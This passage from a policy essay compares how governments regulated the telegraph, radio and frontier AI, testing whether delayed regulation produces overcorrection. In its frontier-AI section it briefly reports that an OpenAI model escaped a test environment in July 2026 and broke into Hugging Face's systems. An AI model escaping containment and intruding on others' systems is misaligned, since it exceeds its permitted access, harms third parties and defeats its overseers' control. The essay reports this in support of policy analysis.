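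Congress responded that year with the Telegraph Act. Companies that accepted its terms could build along post roads and across public land. In return, the government could buy their lines after five years at a price set by appraisers, but it never used this option. Wolff, in *The Telegraph Act of 1866*, sees the debate behind the Act as a bold response to a monopoly of unprecedented size, though historians often dismiss the Act itself as a weak compromise.

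Reformers wanted a "postal telegraph", which would either compete with Western Union or replace it. Members of Congress introduced more than seventy bills for one between 1866 and 1890. British nationalisation encouraged them, and in 1873 the Postmaster General recommended the idea. In *A Letter to the Postmaster-General*, Western Union's president called the official's statements about the company "erroneous, unjust and personal". Nonnenmacher writes that the company's lobbyists blocked almost all legislation, and that the few rules that passed either helped Western Union or went unenforced.

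Between 1867 and 1900, Western Union's traffic rose from 5.8 million messages a year to 63.2 million, and its average charge fell from $1.09 to 30 cents. It still kept 30 to 40 cents of every dollar of revenue as profit, so it could have charged less. Hochfelder credits the reformers with pushing the company to improve its service, which suggests that the threat of a law had some effect even though the law never passed.

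The Mann-Elkins Act of 1910 finally put interstate telegraph and telephone companies under the Interstate Commerce Commission, which already regulated the railways. The Act required reasonable rates but did not make anyone get permission to open a line or send a message. In 1918, during the First World War, the federal government took over the country's telegraphs and telephones, but it handed them back after a year.

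### The same wait with different results

| | Private operation before national control | Ownership afterwards | Prices | Official approval of messages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| France | Seven years at most | State | Set by the state | Officials could refuse a message |
| Britain | More than twenty years | State | Set by the state | Not normally required |
| United States | 63 years | Private | Subject to federal review | Not normally required |

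Among the three countries, those that waited longer to regulate the telegraph made lighter rules, which is the reverse of what the delay view predicts. France was the only one to license content, and its government had the most reason to fear revolution.

Britain and the United States are the more useful pair to compare. By 1868 both had left the telegraph to private companies for about twenty years, and people in both countries complained about prices and service. Parliament nationalised the industry that year, while Congress argued about it for another four decades. Delay can't explain the difference, because it was about the same in both countries.

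The newspapers' interests may partly explain why Britain nationalised the telegraph and the United States did not. British papers wanted nationalisation because they expected it to make news cheaper, and it did. In America the most powerful news organisation, the Associated Press, was a close ally of Western Union. American telegraph companies also had a much stronger incentive to fight nationalisation if they doubted that Congress would pay as well as Parliament had.

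There was plenty of public anger in the United States. John's *Robber Barons Redux* describes popular magazine cartoons of the 1880s that attacked the financier Jay Gould, who had won control of Western Union in 1881, for manipulating the markets. This weakens a possible defense of the delay view, that Americans were never angry enough to force a heavy law because expensive telegrams ruin few lives. The anger did not overcome the company's influence in Congress, an outcome closer to Collingridge's prediction that entrenched interests will obstruct late control.

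### Private restriction

The American record looks less permissive if private restrictions count. In *Rehearsal for Media Regulation*, Blondheim (2004) describes a debate in Congress that lasted more than a generation, about Western Union and the Associated Press, which critics called a "double-headed monopoly". Few Americans sent telegrams, but Blondheim points out that nearly everyone who could read a newspaper depended on the Associated Press for news that came by wire. A paper that could not get that news on reasonable terms had a serious problem, even without official censorship.

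Government decisions also helped create the monopoly. In 1852 the Supreme Court ruled that a rival telegraph design infringed Morse's patent, and companies using that design then merged with Morse's. In *Network Nation*, John (2015) argues that political decisions at every level of government, as well as technology and economics, determined who had access to the network.

This is a good argument that the absence of licensing does not mean freedom for everyone. A dominant company can refuse customers, favour its allies and keep prices high. But unlike the French state, it could not jail a competitor, and a rival, Postal Telegraph, won 10 to 20 percent of the market at various times. General law could also break up private power. The telephone company AT&T bought control of Western Union in 1909 but gave it up in 1913 because it feared an antitrust case.

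The argument suggests that a private company may impose the restrictions if the government waits, which is a reason to act early on monopoly and fair access. It does not show that the government itself will later overreact. If Western Union's critics were right, Congress did too little for most of the period.

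## Radio licensing in the United States and Britain

Unlike printers, two radio stations using the same frequency can drown out each other's broadcasts, so somebody had to decide who could transmit where. Both the United States and Britain went much further than preventing interference. American officials came to judge what stations broadcast, and Britain allowed only one organisation to broadcast.

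### Why stations interfere

A station transmits a steady wave, called the carrier, and varies its strength to match the sound of the programme. A receiver picks out the station by tuning to its frequency. If two stations share a frequency, the receiver picks up their combined wave and can't separate them, so the listener hears both programmes at once. The interference can be worse when the frequencies differ slightly. If one carrier runs at 1,000,000 cycles a second and another at 1,001,000, the combined wave swells and fades 1,000 times a second, which the listener hears as a whistle.

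Each station also takes up a range of frequencies. A programme with sounds of up to 5,000 cycles a second spreads the signal 5 kilocycles to either side of the carrier, so it needs about 10 kilocycles. The American broadcasting band of the mid-1920s ran from 550 to 1,500 kilocycles, enough for 96 channels. Stations far apart could use the same channel, but strong stations in the same city needed about 50 kilocycles between them, which left room for only 20 stations in a city. Chicago had more than 40, so unless the band grew, they had to share time or some had to close.

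### The Titanic and the first radio Acts

Congress passed its first radio law after radio had helped in a rescue at sea. In January 1909 the liner *Republic* collided with another ship in fog off Nantucket. The *Republic*'s operator used battery power to radio for help, and rescuers moved about 1,650 people to safety. A 1910 Act required ocean-going ships with 50 or more passengers to carry a radio and a skilled operator. Howeth (1963), in *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy*, points out that the Act increased the number of stations without regulating how anyone used them.

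Much of the pressure for the broader Radio Act of 1912 came from abroad. The Senate had failed for years to ratify an international radio convention signed in Berlin in 1906, and in late 1911 the other members withdrew America's invitation to their next conference. The Senate soon ratified the convention, and the country then needed a law to carry it out. Many accounts, including a page by the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center, attribute the act to the sinking of the *Titanic* in April 1912. Howeth says this is wrong, because a Senate subcommittee had reported the bill before the ship sank.

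Howeth thinks the *Titanic* disaster ensured that the bill passed. The disaster also hastened a separate law in July 1912 that required ships to carry a second operator and backup power. A ship within about 20 miles of the *Titanic* had missed the distress call because its only operator had gone off duty. Howeth was a naval officer, and the Navy had lobbied for regulation, but his argument about the bill rests on dates that anyone can check.

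The 1912 Act required every private station and operator to have a licence, gave distress calls priority and confined amateurs to frequencies above 1,500 kilocycles. It gave officials no grounds for refusing an applicant. Congress passed this fairly light law after about a decade of growing interference and a disaster that killed more than 1,500 people, although the delay view predicts a heavy law in those circumstances.

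### Hoover's voluntary system

Regular broadcasting began in November 1920, when a Pittsburgh station announced the results of the presidential election. *The Rationality of U.S. Regulation of the Broadcast Spectrum* (Hazlett, 1990) reports that the United States had 576 stations by the end of 1922. The Commerce Department had put them on a single frequency, and when that frequency filled up, Commerce Secretary Herbert Hoover refused further licences. In the *Intercity* case of February 1923, an appeals court held that he had to license every applicant, though he could still choose each station's frequency and hours.

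Hoover responded by opening about 70 channels and giving the larger broadcasters the clearer ones. When channels ran short, he made stations share time and left new applications unanswered, in defiance of the ruling. This was licensing in practice, because new broadcasters had to wait for consent that Hoover had no legal right to withhold.

A newcomer could still buy an existing station, since the department let the licence pass to the buyer. The *Chicago Tribune* bought one for $50,000 in 1924. When the Chicago Federation of Labor applied for a free licence instead, the department replied in January 1926 that every frequency was taken. A lawyer for the American Civil Liberties Union told Congress that a station would cost the Federation $250,000. AT&T sold its New York station WEAF in September 1926 for $1 million, of which $800,000 was for the frequency.

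Hoover wanted a law that would let him refuse licences, and the broadcasters who came to his yearly conferences from 1922 to 1925 supported him. He later recalled that members of Congress kept answering that the voluntary system "is working well, so why bother?" By his account, Congress delayed because little harm was building up.

### The breakdown of 1926

In April 1926 a federal court in Illinois ruled in favour of Zenith, a company that had broadcast on a frequency Hoover had not assigned to it. The court held that he had no power over frequencies or hours. Hoover asked the Justice Department for its opinion instead of appealing, and on 8 July the acting attorney general agreed with the court. Stations still needed a licence, but they could now choose their own frequency, power and hours.

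A magazine reported that about 75 new stations had opened by December and that a similar number had changed frequency. The available figures suggest that many more followed:

| Date | Stations |
| --- | --- |
| End of 1922 | 576 |
| 1923 to August 1924 | Between 527 and 591 |
| 1927 | About 750 |
| 1933 | About 600 |

The last two totals are estimates based on Hazlett's figures for educational stations, which numbered 98 in 1927 (about 13 percent of all stations) and 43 in 1933 (about 7 percent). If the total was still near its 1924 level when the breakdown began, far more than 75 stations must have opened during it. The Supreme Court later put the number at almost 200.

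Hoover did little to limit the damage. He held no conference in 1926, although nearly all the broadcasters wanted him to arrange a voluntary truce. One senator said this seemed "almost like an invitation to the broadcasters to do their worst". Hazlett concludes that Hoover let the confusion grow in order to force Congress to act. Hoover may have doubted that he would win an appeal, but that doesn't explain why he didn't try to arrange a truce.

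The courts had meanwhile begun to deal with interference. In September 1926 a Chicago station moved close to the frequency of WGN, the *Tribune*'s station. The newspaper sued in state court, in the case known as *Oak Leaves*. Judge Francis Wilson had no precedent on radio, so he reasoned from the law on trade names and water rights. WGN had spent money on its station and taught the public where to find it, and he held that being first gave it the better right. In November he ordered the other station to stay at least 50 kilocycles from WGN's frequency until a final hearing.

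### The Radio Act of 1927

In December 1926 both houses of Congress passed a resolution that required broadcasters to sign away any claim to own a frequency. The Radio Act followed on 23 February 1927, seven and a half months after the breakdown began. It set up a five-member Federal Radio Commission, which could grant a licence if doing so served the "public interest, convenience, or necessity". The Act also barred foreigners from holding licences and required stations that gave time to one election candidate to treat that candidate's rivals equally.

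If the only harm was interference, the Act meets two of the tests of overcorrection. It went well beyond that harm by also covering foreign ownership and one-sided election broadcasts, neither of which causes interference. Congress also had a lighter tool available, since it could have given Hoover the legal power to do what he had been doing until April.

The breakdown explains the timing of the Act much better than its contents. Congress ignored warnings for years, then passed a heavy law within months of a sudden crisis that angered listeners, which fits the delay view. But the heaviest part of the Act, the public-interest test, was older than the crisis. Hoover had been asking for radio legislation since the early 1920s, and his proposals always included such a test. The industry conference of 1925 also endorsed it, at a time when interference was not a serious problem.

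Congress intended the commission to hand most of its licensing powers to the Commerce Department after a year. Congress instead extended the arrangement annually, and then created a permanent Federal Communications Commission (FCC) in the Communications Act of 1934. Hazlett (2014) says the 1934 Act re-enacted the 1927 law in whole.

### How licensing became control of content

The 1927 Act gave the commission no power of censorship. But there were too few frequencies for all the stations, so the commission needed some basis for choosing among the stations.

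The Federal Radio Commission first sent the stations that had lost most from the breakdown back to their old frequencies. In July 1927 it refused to renew 83 licences. In May 1928, in General Order 32, it told 164 stations to show why they should stay on the air, and dozens of them closed. General Order 40, issued that August, rearranged the whole band and set aside 40 channels that would each carry only one powerful station at night. Commercial stations, usually members of a network, got most of the best assignments. Universities mostly got part-time assignments, which were hard to sustain, and many gave up.

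These orders affected what people could hear, although they read like engineering rules. Sidak (2003) argues in *An Economic Theory of Censorship* that broadcasting rules that seem to concern only industry structure can help a government influence content, and that courts examine such rules less strictly. By 1929 the commission was explaining its choices partly in terms of programmes. It said it did not license stations to serve the selfish interests of individuals or groups, but it made an exception for advertising because advertisers paid for the service. A soap company could therefore buy airtime to advertise, while a station run to promote a cause was at a disadvantage.

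Two cases then established that the commission could close a station because of what its owner had said. John Brinkley, a Kansas doctor, was famous for transplanting goat glands into men to restore their virility. On his station, KFKB, he read letters from listeners he had never examined and prescribed remedies by number, and the druggists who sold them paid him a share. The commission refused to renew his licence in 1930, and an appeals court upheld the refusal the next year. The court reasoned that the commission had not inspected any programme before broadcast and had only considered Brinkley's past conduct.

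The other case involved political speech. Robert Shuler, a Methodist minister in Los Angeles, used his church's station, KGEF, to accuse city officials and judges of corruption and to attack Catholics and Jews. The commission refused to renew the licence in 1931, and the same court upheld the decision in 1932. The judges said that Shuler's right to speak did not entitle him to a licence.

The court's reasoning in the Shuler case is hard to reconcile with *Near v. Minnesota*. In that case, decided the year before, the Supreme Court considered how a press law operated and not just its wording. The commission did not read scripts in advance, but an owner who could lose the station at the next renewal had a strong reason to avoid anything the commissioners might dislike. Brinkley's listeners needed protection from dangerous advice, but prosecuting him for fraud or unlawful medical practice would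 have provided it more directly. The state could have addressed Shuler's accusations through libel law.

### Coase, Hazlett and the market in frequencies

The standard defence of radio licensing was that frequencies are scarce. In his 1959 article "The Federal Communications Commission", the economist Ronald Coase pointed out that land is scarce too, yet governments let people own and sell it instead of holding hearings to decide who should have it. He proposed the same for radio frequencies. Essential Scholars (2023) explains that he wanted policy to get the most value out of the airwaves, not simply to minimise interference.

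Suppose one station would earn $100,000 a year with a frequency to itself and another would earn $60,000, but neither would earn anything if both broadcast. If the government gives the frequency to the second station, the first can offer it $80,000 a year for the frequency, and both will be better off. If the government gives the frequency to the first station, that station will keep it. Either way, the station that would earn more ends up broadcasting, so the government needs to settle who owns the frequency but doesn't need to judge who would use it best.

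Something similar had already happened in Washington, where the stations WRC and WCAP shared a frequency. They worked out a timetable between themselves, and WRC eventually bought WCAP's hours.

Hazlett shows that Coase was wrong to think Congress had chosen licensing by mistake, without anyone having seriously considered using prices. The Commerce Department's chief lawyer described the trade in stations to a Senate committee in 1926, and one senator immediately objected to it. Clarence Dill, the senator who wrote the 1927 Act, said the chaos did not worry him very much because it "will be righted as a matter of business". He wanted the government to keep complete control of the right to use the air.

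Hazlett's own explanation is a bargain between the large stations and politicians, much as Stigler's theory of regulation would predict. The large stations kept their frequencies free of charge and no longer had to fear newcomers. Politicians gained influence over a powerful medium, because every station now depended on a commission that Congress could pressure. Hazlett's best evidence is one of the commission's first decisions, its refusal in April 1927 to widen the broadcasting band. A wider band would have relieved the crowding, but it would also have let in competitors. At their 1925 conference, the large broadcasters had voted against widening the band, and a trade magazine called for the commission to close about 400 stations instead.

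The commission said that a wider band would inconvenience listeners because they would need new sets. Hazlett replies that listeners could have kept their old sets and lost nothing. This seems right, although a station that few sets could receive would have struggled to find advertisers.

Hazlett is less convincing on *Oak Leaves*, which was a temporary order by one trial judge in one state. Another court might have disagreed, and radio signals cross state lines. Hazlett thinks the ruling alarmed Congress into acting, but the economist Charlotte Twight has objected that Congress was moving towards a law months earlier. The bargain also did not give all broadcasters what they wanted. After *Oak Leaves* some hoped to own their frequencies outright, and the Act denied them that.

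### The fear of a political monopoly

Moss and Fein (2003), in *Radio Regulation Revisited*, accept that Congress understood the property option, but think it had an honest reason to reject it. Legislators feared that a few owners would buy the stations and control what the country heard. Hoover told Congress in 1924 that no person or group should ever have the right to decide what reached the American people by radio. Representative Luther Johnson of Texas argued in 1926 that if a trust bought every newspaper in the country, its opponents could start new ones, but if it bought the stations, there might be no frequencies left.

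Moss and Fein compare frequencies with votes. A market in votes would be economically efficient, since people who cared little about an election could sell to people who cared a lot, but hardly anyone would call the result democratic. They also point to the ban on foreign owners. A station is worth less if foreigners can't bid for it, so a law written to benefit station owners would probably have left the ban out.

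The ban is only modest evidence of a fear of monopoly, because it also kept out foreign competitors. The speeches are stronger evidence, because Hoover and others voiced this fear well before the *Oak Leaves* ruling and so did not invent it to justify a response to that case. But fear of monopoly doesn't explain why the government had to judge what stations said, since Congress could have let people own frequencies and limited how many any one company could hold. It also doesn't fit what the commission did, because a regulator worried about too few voices should have welcomed a wider band and protected the small stations.

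Moss and Fein concede that the commission favoured commercial broadcasters from the beginning, but they see no proof that Congress had planned this with the industry. Their account better explains why Congress insisted on public control, while Hazlett's better explains how the commission used it. Congress had seven years to object to the commission's choices before it re-enacted the law in 1934. Congress was also slow to give up control over who got a frequency. The government began to auction licences only in July 1994, 35 years after Coase's article (Hazlett, Porter and Smith, 2010, *Radio Spectrum and the Disruptive Clarity of Ronald Coase*).

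### Britain's early licences

Britain regulated radio before it had regular broadcasts. Guglielmo Marconi set up his wireless company in London in 1897, and Parliament passed the Wireless Telegraphy Act in August 1904. The Act required anyone who wanted to send or receive wireless signals to get a licence from the Postmaster-General.

Hansard's *Second Reading* (1904) records the two reasons that the Postmaster-General, Lord Stanley, gave the House of Commons. The government had to be able to control wireless in time of danger, and it should not let a big monopoly grow up which "the State might have to purchase". He had the telephone in mind, and Britain had also paid a great deal for its telegraphs. Another minister, the Earl of Selborne, told the House of Lords that uncontrolled stations along the coast would drown one another out (Hansard, 1904), twenty years before interference became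 a crisis in America.

The Act was not especially harsh at first. Stanley promised that no experimenter would be turned down without his personal approval, and he added a clause that exempted some private stations from any rent or royalty (Hansard, 1904). The Act was also due to expire in July 1906. But Hansard's *Wireless Telegraphy Act 1904*, an index of debates, lists it under bills to continue expiring laws as late as 1948. A sunset clause had helped to end press licensing in 1695, but this one did not end radio licensing, presumably because renewing the Act had become routine.

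Britain acted early, but it also acted in a hurry. The bill went from its second reading in the Commons to its second reading in the Lords in three days, at the very end of the session. Thomas Lough, an MP, complained that the government was rushing it through and that any mistake might do much harm.

American listeners needed no licence, while British licences could set detailed conditions. The Museum of Technology's *Wireless Telegraphy License 1923* describes one for Francis Freeland, whose father had to apply because Freeland was under 21. His aerial could be no more than 100 feet high, and he could not use one kind of equipment between nine and eleven at night.

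When companies asked to start broadcasting in 1922, the Post Office persuaded the main radio manufacturers to form a single British Broadcasting Company and licensed no rival service. The company received a share of listeners' licence fees, and at first listeners had to buy sets made by its members. In 1927 it became a public corporation, the BBC, whose monopoly lasted until 1955 for television and 1973 for radio.

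| | United States after 1927 | Britain under the BBC monopoly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who could broadcast | Hundreds of licensed stations | One organisation |
| Permission to listen | Not needed | Licence and fee |
| Official power over content | Refusal to renew a licence | Ministers could forbid a broadcast |
| Length | Public-interest licensing continues | 33 years for television stations, 51 for radio, counted from 1922 |

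Britain regulated radio more heavily than the United States in most respects. Ministers rarely used their formal veto, but they had other ways to apply pressure. During the general strike of 1926, John Reith, who ran the BBC, kept the leader of the Labour Party off the air after the government objected.

### Whether timing explains the difference

Britain clearly acted early and still imposed heavy control, which counts against the view that delay leads to overcorrection. The United States is harder to classify. It required licences from 1912, before broadcasting began, and left stations free to choose their frequencies for less than eight months. If we count the whole period in which Congress ignored Hoover's requests for legislation, the delay was about five years, but the resulting law was still less restrictive than Britain's.

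Post Office officials had seen how crowded the American airwaves were by 1922 and wanted to avoid the same problem, so a defender of the delay view can argue that Britain was reacting to American harm. But the officials already had power over every transmitter in the country and could have licensed several broadcasters on separate frequencies. The manufacturers' share in the arrangement also suggests that their interests shaped it.

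The two countries differed in other ways that probably mattered more than timing. The British Post Office already ran the telegraphs and was ready to take on wireless, while American telegraphs were private. Britain is small and close to other countries, so it had fewer frequencies to share out. The American constitution protected free speech. This did not prevent Shuler from losing his licence, but it would have made a government monopoly very hard to defend. Moss and Fein note that no other country chose a market in frequencies either, whether it had waited or not.

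Timing may still have had an effect, but acting early would have made strong control easier, which is the opposite of what the delay view predicts. Selborne wanted strong public control, and he told the Lords that the state should act before private owners acquired "vested rights" that it would have to buy out "at an immense cost". In 1922 the British Post Office had almost nobody to buy out. By 1927 American companies had built hundreds of stations, millions of people listened to them, and a court had begun to treat their frequencies as property. Hazlett thinks that taking over those stations would have meant long lawsuits and the loss of the large broadcasters' support.

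## Rules for frontier AI in the United States and the European Union, 2023 to 2026

The United States began 2026 with no federal law on frontier models and a president who opposed making one. By the end of June, his administration had forced one leading model off the market and restricted the release of another. The European Union, which had passed a broad AI law in 2024, postponed much of it in the summer of 2026. Events in both places are still unfolding, so this case is weaker evidence than the older ones, but we can write down what each explanation predicts before we know the result.

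### Licensing proposals and light rules, 2023 to 2025

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Six months later its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked a Senate subcommittee for a new agency to license the most powerful models. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report by the think tank CSIS, says OpenAI openly advocated licensing in 2023. The delay view can't explain a request that came so early. The interests view can, since a licence might have protected OpenAI from newcomers, and so can the panic view, since chatbots were new and alarming.

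Congress passed no licensing law. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to tell the government about very large training runs and share their safety test results, but they did not need permission to release anything.

California came closer to a heavy rule with SB 1047, the 2024 bill that Dean Ball opposed. According to *SB53 APCP Analysis* (2025), written for a state Assembly committee, the bill would have required developers to assess the risks of their models and adopt reasonable safeguards, subject to outside audit, before release. Developers could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, and a new Board of Frontier Models would have overseen them. The bill stopped short of licensing because developers would have decided for themselves whether a model met the standard.

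Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it selected models by size and cost rather than by how people would use them. But he agreed that California could not "wait for a major catastrophe to occur" before acting.

President Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025, and the federal government also began to oppose state laws on frontier AI. But in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. California then passed SB 53, a lighter successor to the vetoed bill, and New York and Illinois followed with their own laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

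Licensing still had supporters in Congress. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed barring advanced AI systems from interstate commerce until they met safety criteria in a Department of Energy programme (Nextgov/FCW, *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market*, 2025). Their bill did not advance, but it meant that a licensing plan was ready before the events of 2026.

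### Claude Mythos and the June restrictions

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The model was so good at hacking that the company gave it only to selected organisations, so that they could secure their software first. The eighteen months that Anthropic had given governments to act, starting in October 2024, ended the same month. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), a review of the public evidence by the research institute Epoch AI, found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, but that the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

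After months of dismissing the national security risks of AI, the White House changed its attitude remarkably, according to Bullock (2026) in *Congress Should Do Something*. The Hoover Institution reports that Trump was due to sign an executive order on frontier models in May but withdrew it, saying that it "could've been a blocker". Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks and the entrepreneur Elon Musk had lobbied against it. Trump signed the order on 2 June with one main change, which cut the time for government review from 90 days to 30, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases*.

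The text of Executive Order 14409, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up the following system:

1. The government develops a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
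2. A developer may ask whether a model it is working on qualifies.
3. The developer may give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

Section 3(c) adds that nothing in this part of the order authorises mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting".

The government acted before the system was ready. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of its new Mythos 5 model for the general public. Within days the administration banned foreigners from using Fable, which the Brennan Center (2026) calls chaotic. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), the administration imposed the ban through export controls, which forced both models out of public access. Americans presumably lost access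 too because a company that serves the public online cannot easily tell which users are foreign.

Two weeks later, on 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would first release GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of government-vetted organisations, as Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports.

The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an article in the legal publication Lawfare, it was still unclear in October which models the framework covered, who was allowed to see it, and whether companies could share their models with other governments. Companies have nevertheless continued to release frontier models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 in November.

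### Whether this is de facto licensing

The White House denies that it approves releases, and section 3(c) supports the denial on paper. A legal argument from Just Security, a law and policy site, also supports the denial. The site points out that the president could not have created a licensing requirement without authority from a statute, and expects that courts would quickly stop any attempt.

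In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), Ball argues that the order, whatever its wording, established an involuntary system of approval in practice, and he cites the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 as proof. His main complaint is that nobody knows what a company must do to get approval. He thinks even the administration does not know what standards would make it comfortable with the broad release of a model as capable as Mythos.

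GPT-5.6 is the better example of de facto licensing, because OpenAI held back a general release until officials were satisfied and no statute required it to. Export controls have a basis in statute, and the government applied them to Fable after its release, so that episode was closer to a product recall.

Herbert Hoover's system for radio in the 1920s was similar, and it lasted until a company challenged it in court. An AI company could do the same, but it might hesitate to sue officials whose goodwill it needs for its next model.

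Some critics raised the problem before the restrictions began. On the day Trump signed the order, Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) welcomed its rejection of licensing but warned that the review could still become a gatekeeping system that favours incumbents (*White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails*, ICLE, 2026).

Ball also thinks approval is expensive. In passages quoted by Willison (2026), he says that a model is most profitable in the few months after release, before competitors catch up, so every week of delay uses up part of that time. If the profitable period lasted four months, a 30-day wait would take up a quarter of it, unless the company could run the review alongside its own testing. He adds that nobody builds a $100 billion data centre to serve only the hundred or so companies that the government allows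 to use a model.

He proposes regulating the companies rather than judging each model separately. Government-certified auditors would check each company against its own published safety framework, according to a summary by SmarterX. This goes further than the small steps he favoured in 2025, but builds on the disclosure rules he already supported.

### The bills in Congress

By September, members of Congress had introduced dozens of bills on AI, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). The main proposals on frontier models became much stricter between June and December.

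The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June, included a voluntary federal programme for testing models. It would also have blocked state laws on the development of AI models for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Bullock thought the draft was the best federal framework yet proposed, but that it restricted state laws so much that it would do more harm than good as written.

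In July 2026, an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Days later, two members of Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, according to *The Framework Podcast 07.28.2026* (2026). Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing models to another bill, the FRONTIER Act (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

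Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July with four cosponsors. They turned the June draft's provisions on frontier models into a bill in seven weeks, which *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* calls fast for Congress on any subject. The July version covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts developers that spend more on AI into higher tiers (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). It addresses catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

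In September, senators from both parties were working on a bill that would let the government block unsafe models but also override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). In a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a coalition that included Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies asked the Senate for binding standards and mandatory independent audits. The coalition cited the summer's incidents and accused AI companies of having "broken the public trust time and again". The Senate talks had stalled by the end of the month, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

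Three serious bills were under consideration by 4 December, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act | Revised FRONTIER Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main sponsors | Senator Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Representatives Beyer and Jacobs (Democrats) and Maloy (Republican) | Representative Trahan (Democrat) |
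| Status | Introduced on 3 December | Discussion draft | Not passed, and Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of this version |
| Approval before release | Required | Not required, but the Commerce Secretary can block a release | Not required, but the government can block a dangerous model |
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Government evaluators placed inside the companies | Independent organisations |
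| Binding federal safety standards | Yes, through the licence | Yes | No |

MONITOR is the only one of the three that would create a full licensing system, but Hashim and colleagues think SAFE AI is the strongest. SAFE AI would cover models that a company uses only internally and make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. The regulator could also limit how fast a company's models improve and require human oversight of AI research. Most of its provisions would take effect only after 18 months, but the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately.

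A fourth bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, would go beyond licensing. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September. According to a November article in Reason, it would outlaw AI that surpasses humans, along with systems that have certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. It has not become law either. Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 will expire with the current Congress, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

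### The European Union

The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT was released. The Act became law in 2024. It bans a few practices and sets detailed requirements for high-risk uses, such as AI that screens job applicants. Companies must test and document these systems before selling them, though in most cases they certify their own compliance.

The original proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models like the one behind ChatGPT, so legislators had to add them in 2023. Developers of the most capable models must now evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. They do not need approval to release a model, but the Commission can require them to withdraw one.

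In July 2026 the EU amended its AI rules to postpone the duties on high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before most of those duties were due to apply. While it gave companies more time to meet these broader rules, it also banned apps that create fake nude images, a clear harm.

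The European record counts in one respect against the view that delay leads to overcorrection, because the EU acted early and still produced broad and demanding rules. It also gives some support to waiting, because the drafters did not foresee the kind of model that would soon matter most, and companies spent years preparing for deadlines that then moved. But legislators were able to change the early law, amending it once before adoption and again before its main duties applied.

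The comparison supports the view that delay leads to overcorrection more strongly when it is limited to frontier models. The EU has had written rules for these models since 2025 and does not require approval. The American government had no comparable rules in June 2026 and restricted two models within a month. But both models came from American companies, so the American government was better placed than the EU to control them, and its intelligence agencies had more reason to want to.

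### How heavy the new rules are

The five features of severity show how much the rules differ:

| | American federal practice since June 2026 | California's SB 53 | EU rules for the most capable models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Permission in advance | Required in practice for at least one model | No | No |
| Breadth | A few of the most capable models | Frontier developers, with most duties on the largest | All very capable general-purpose models |
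| Official discretion | Very wide, with no published criteria | Narrow | Moderate |
| Penalties | Up to 20 years in prison for wilfully breaking export controls | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Duration | No end date | No end date | No end date |

Federal practice relies the most on permission and official discretion but covers the fewest models. If MONITOR passed, federal practice would rely even more on permission, though a published licensing law might give officials less discretion than they have now.

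The Fable ban arguably meets two of the tests of overcorrection. The government feared hacking, yet the ban stopped foreigners from using Fable for anything, including translation and homework. Officials may also have had a less restrictive option. Anthropic had designed Fable to send some risky requests to a weaker model, and officials could have asked for stricter safeguards. They might reply that nobody had shown such safeguards to be reliable, and that they had to decide within days. It's too early to apply the other two tests.

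The July incident, in which OpenAI's model broke into another company's systems during a test, shows that the fear of hacking was reasonable. It also exposes a gap in the June restrictions, which limited who could use a model after release but did not cover testing. Like Dodd-Frank, the restrictions were too strict in one area and too weak in another.

### Delay, danger or interests

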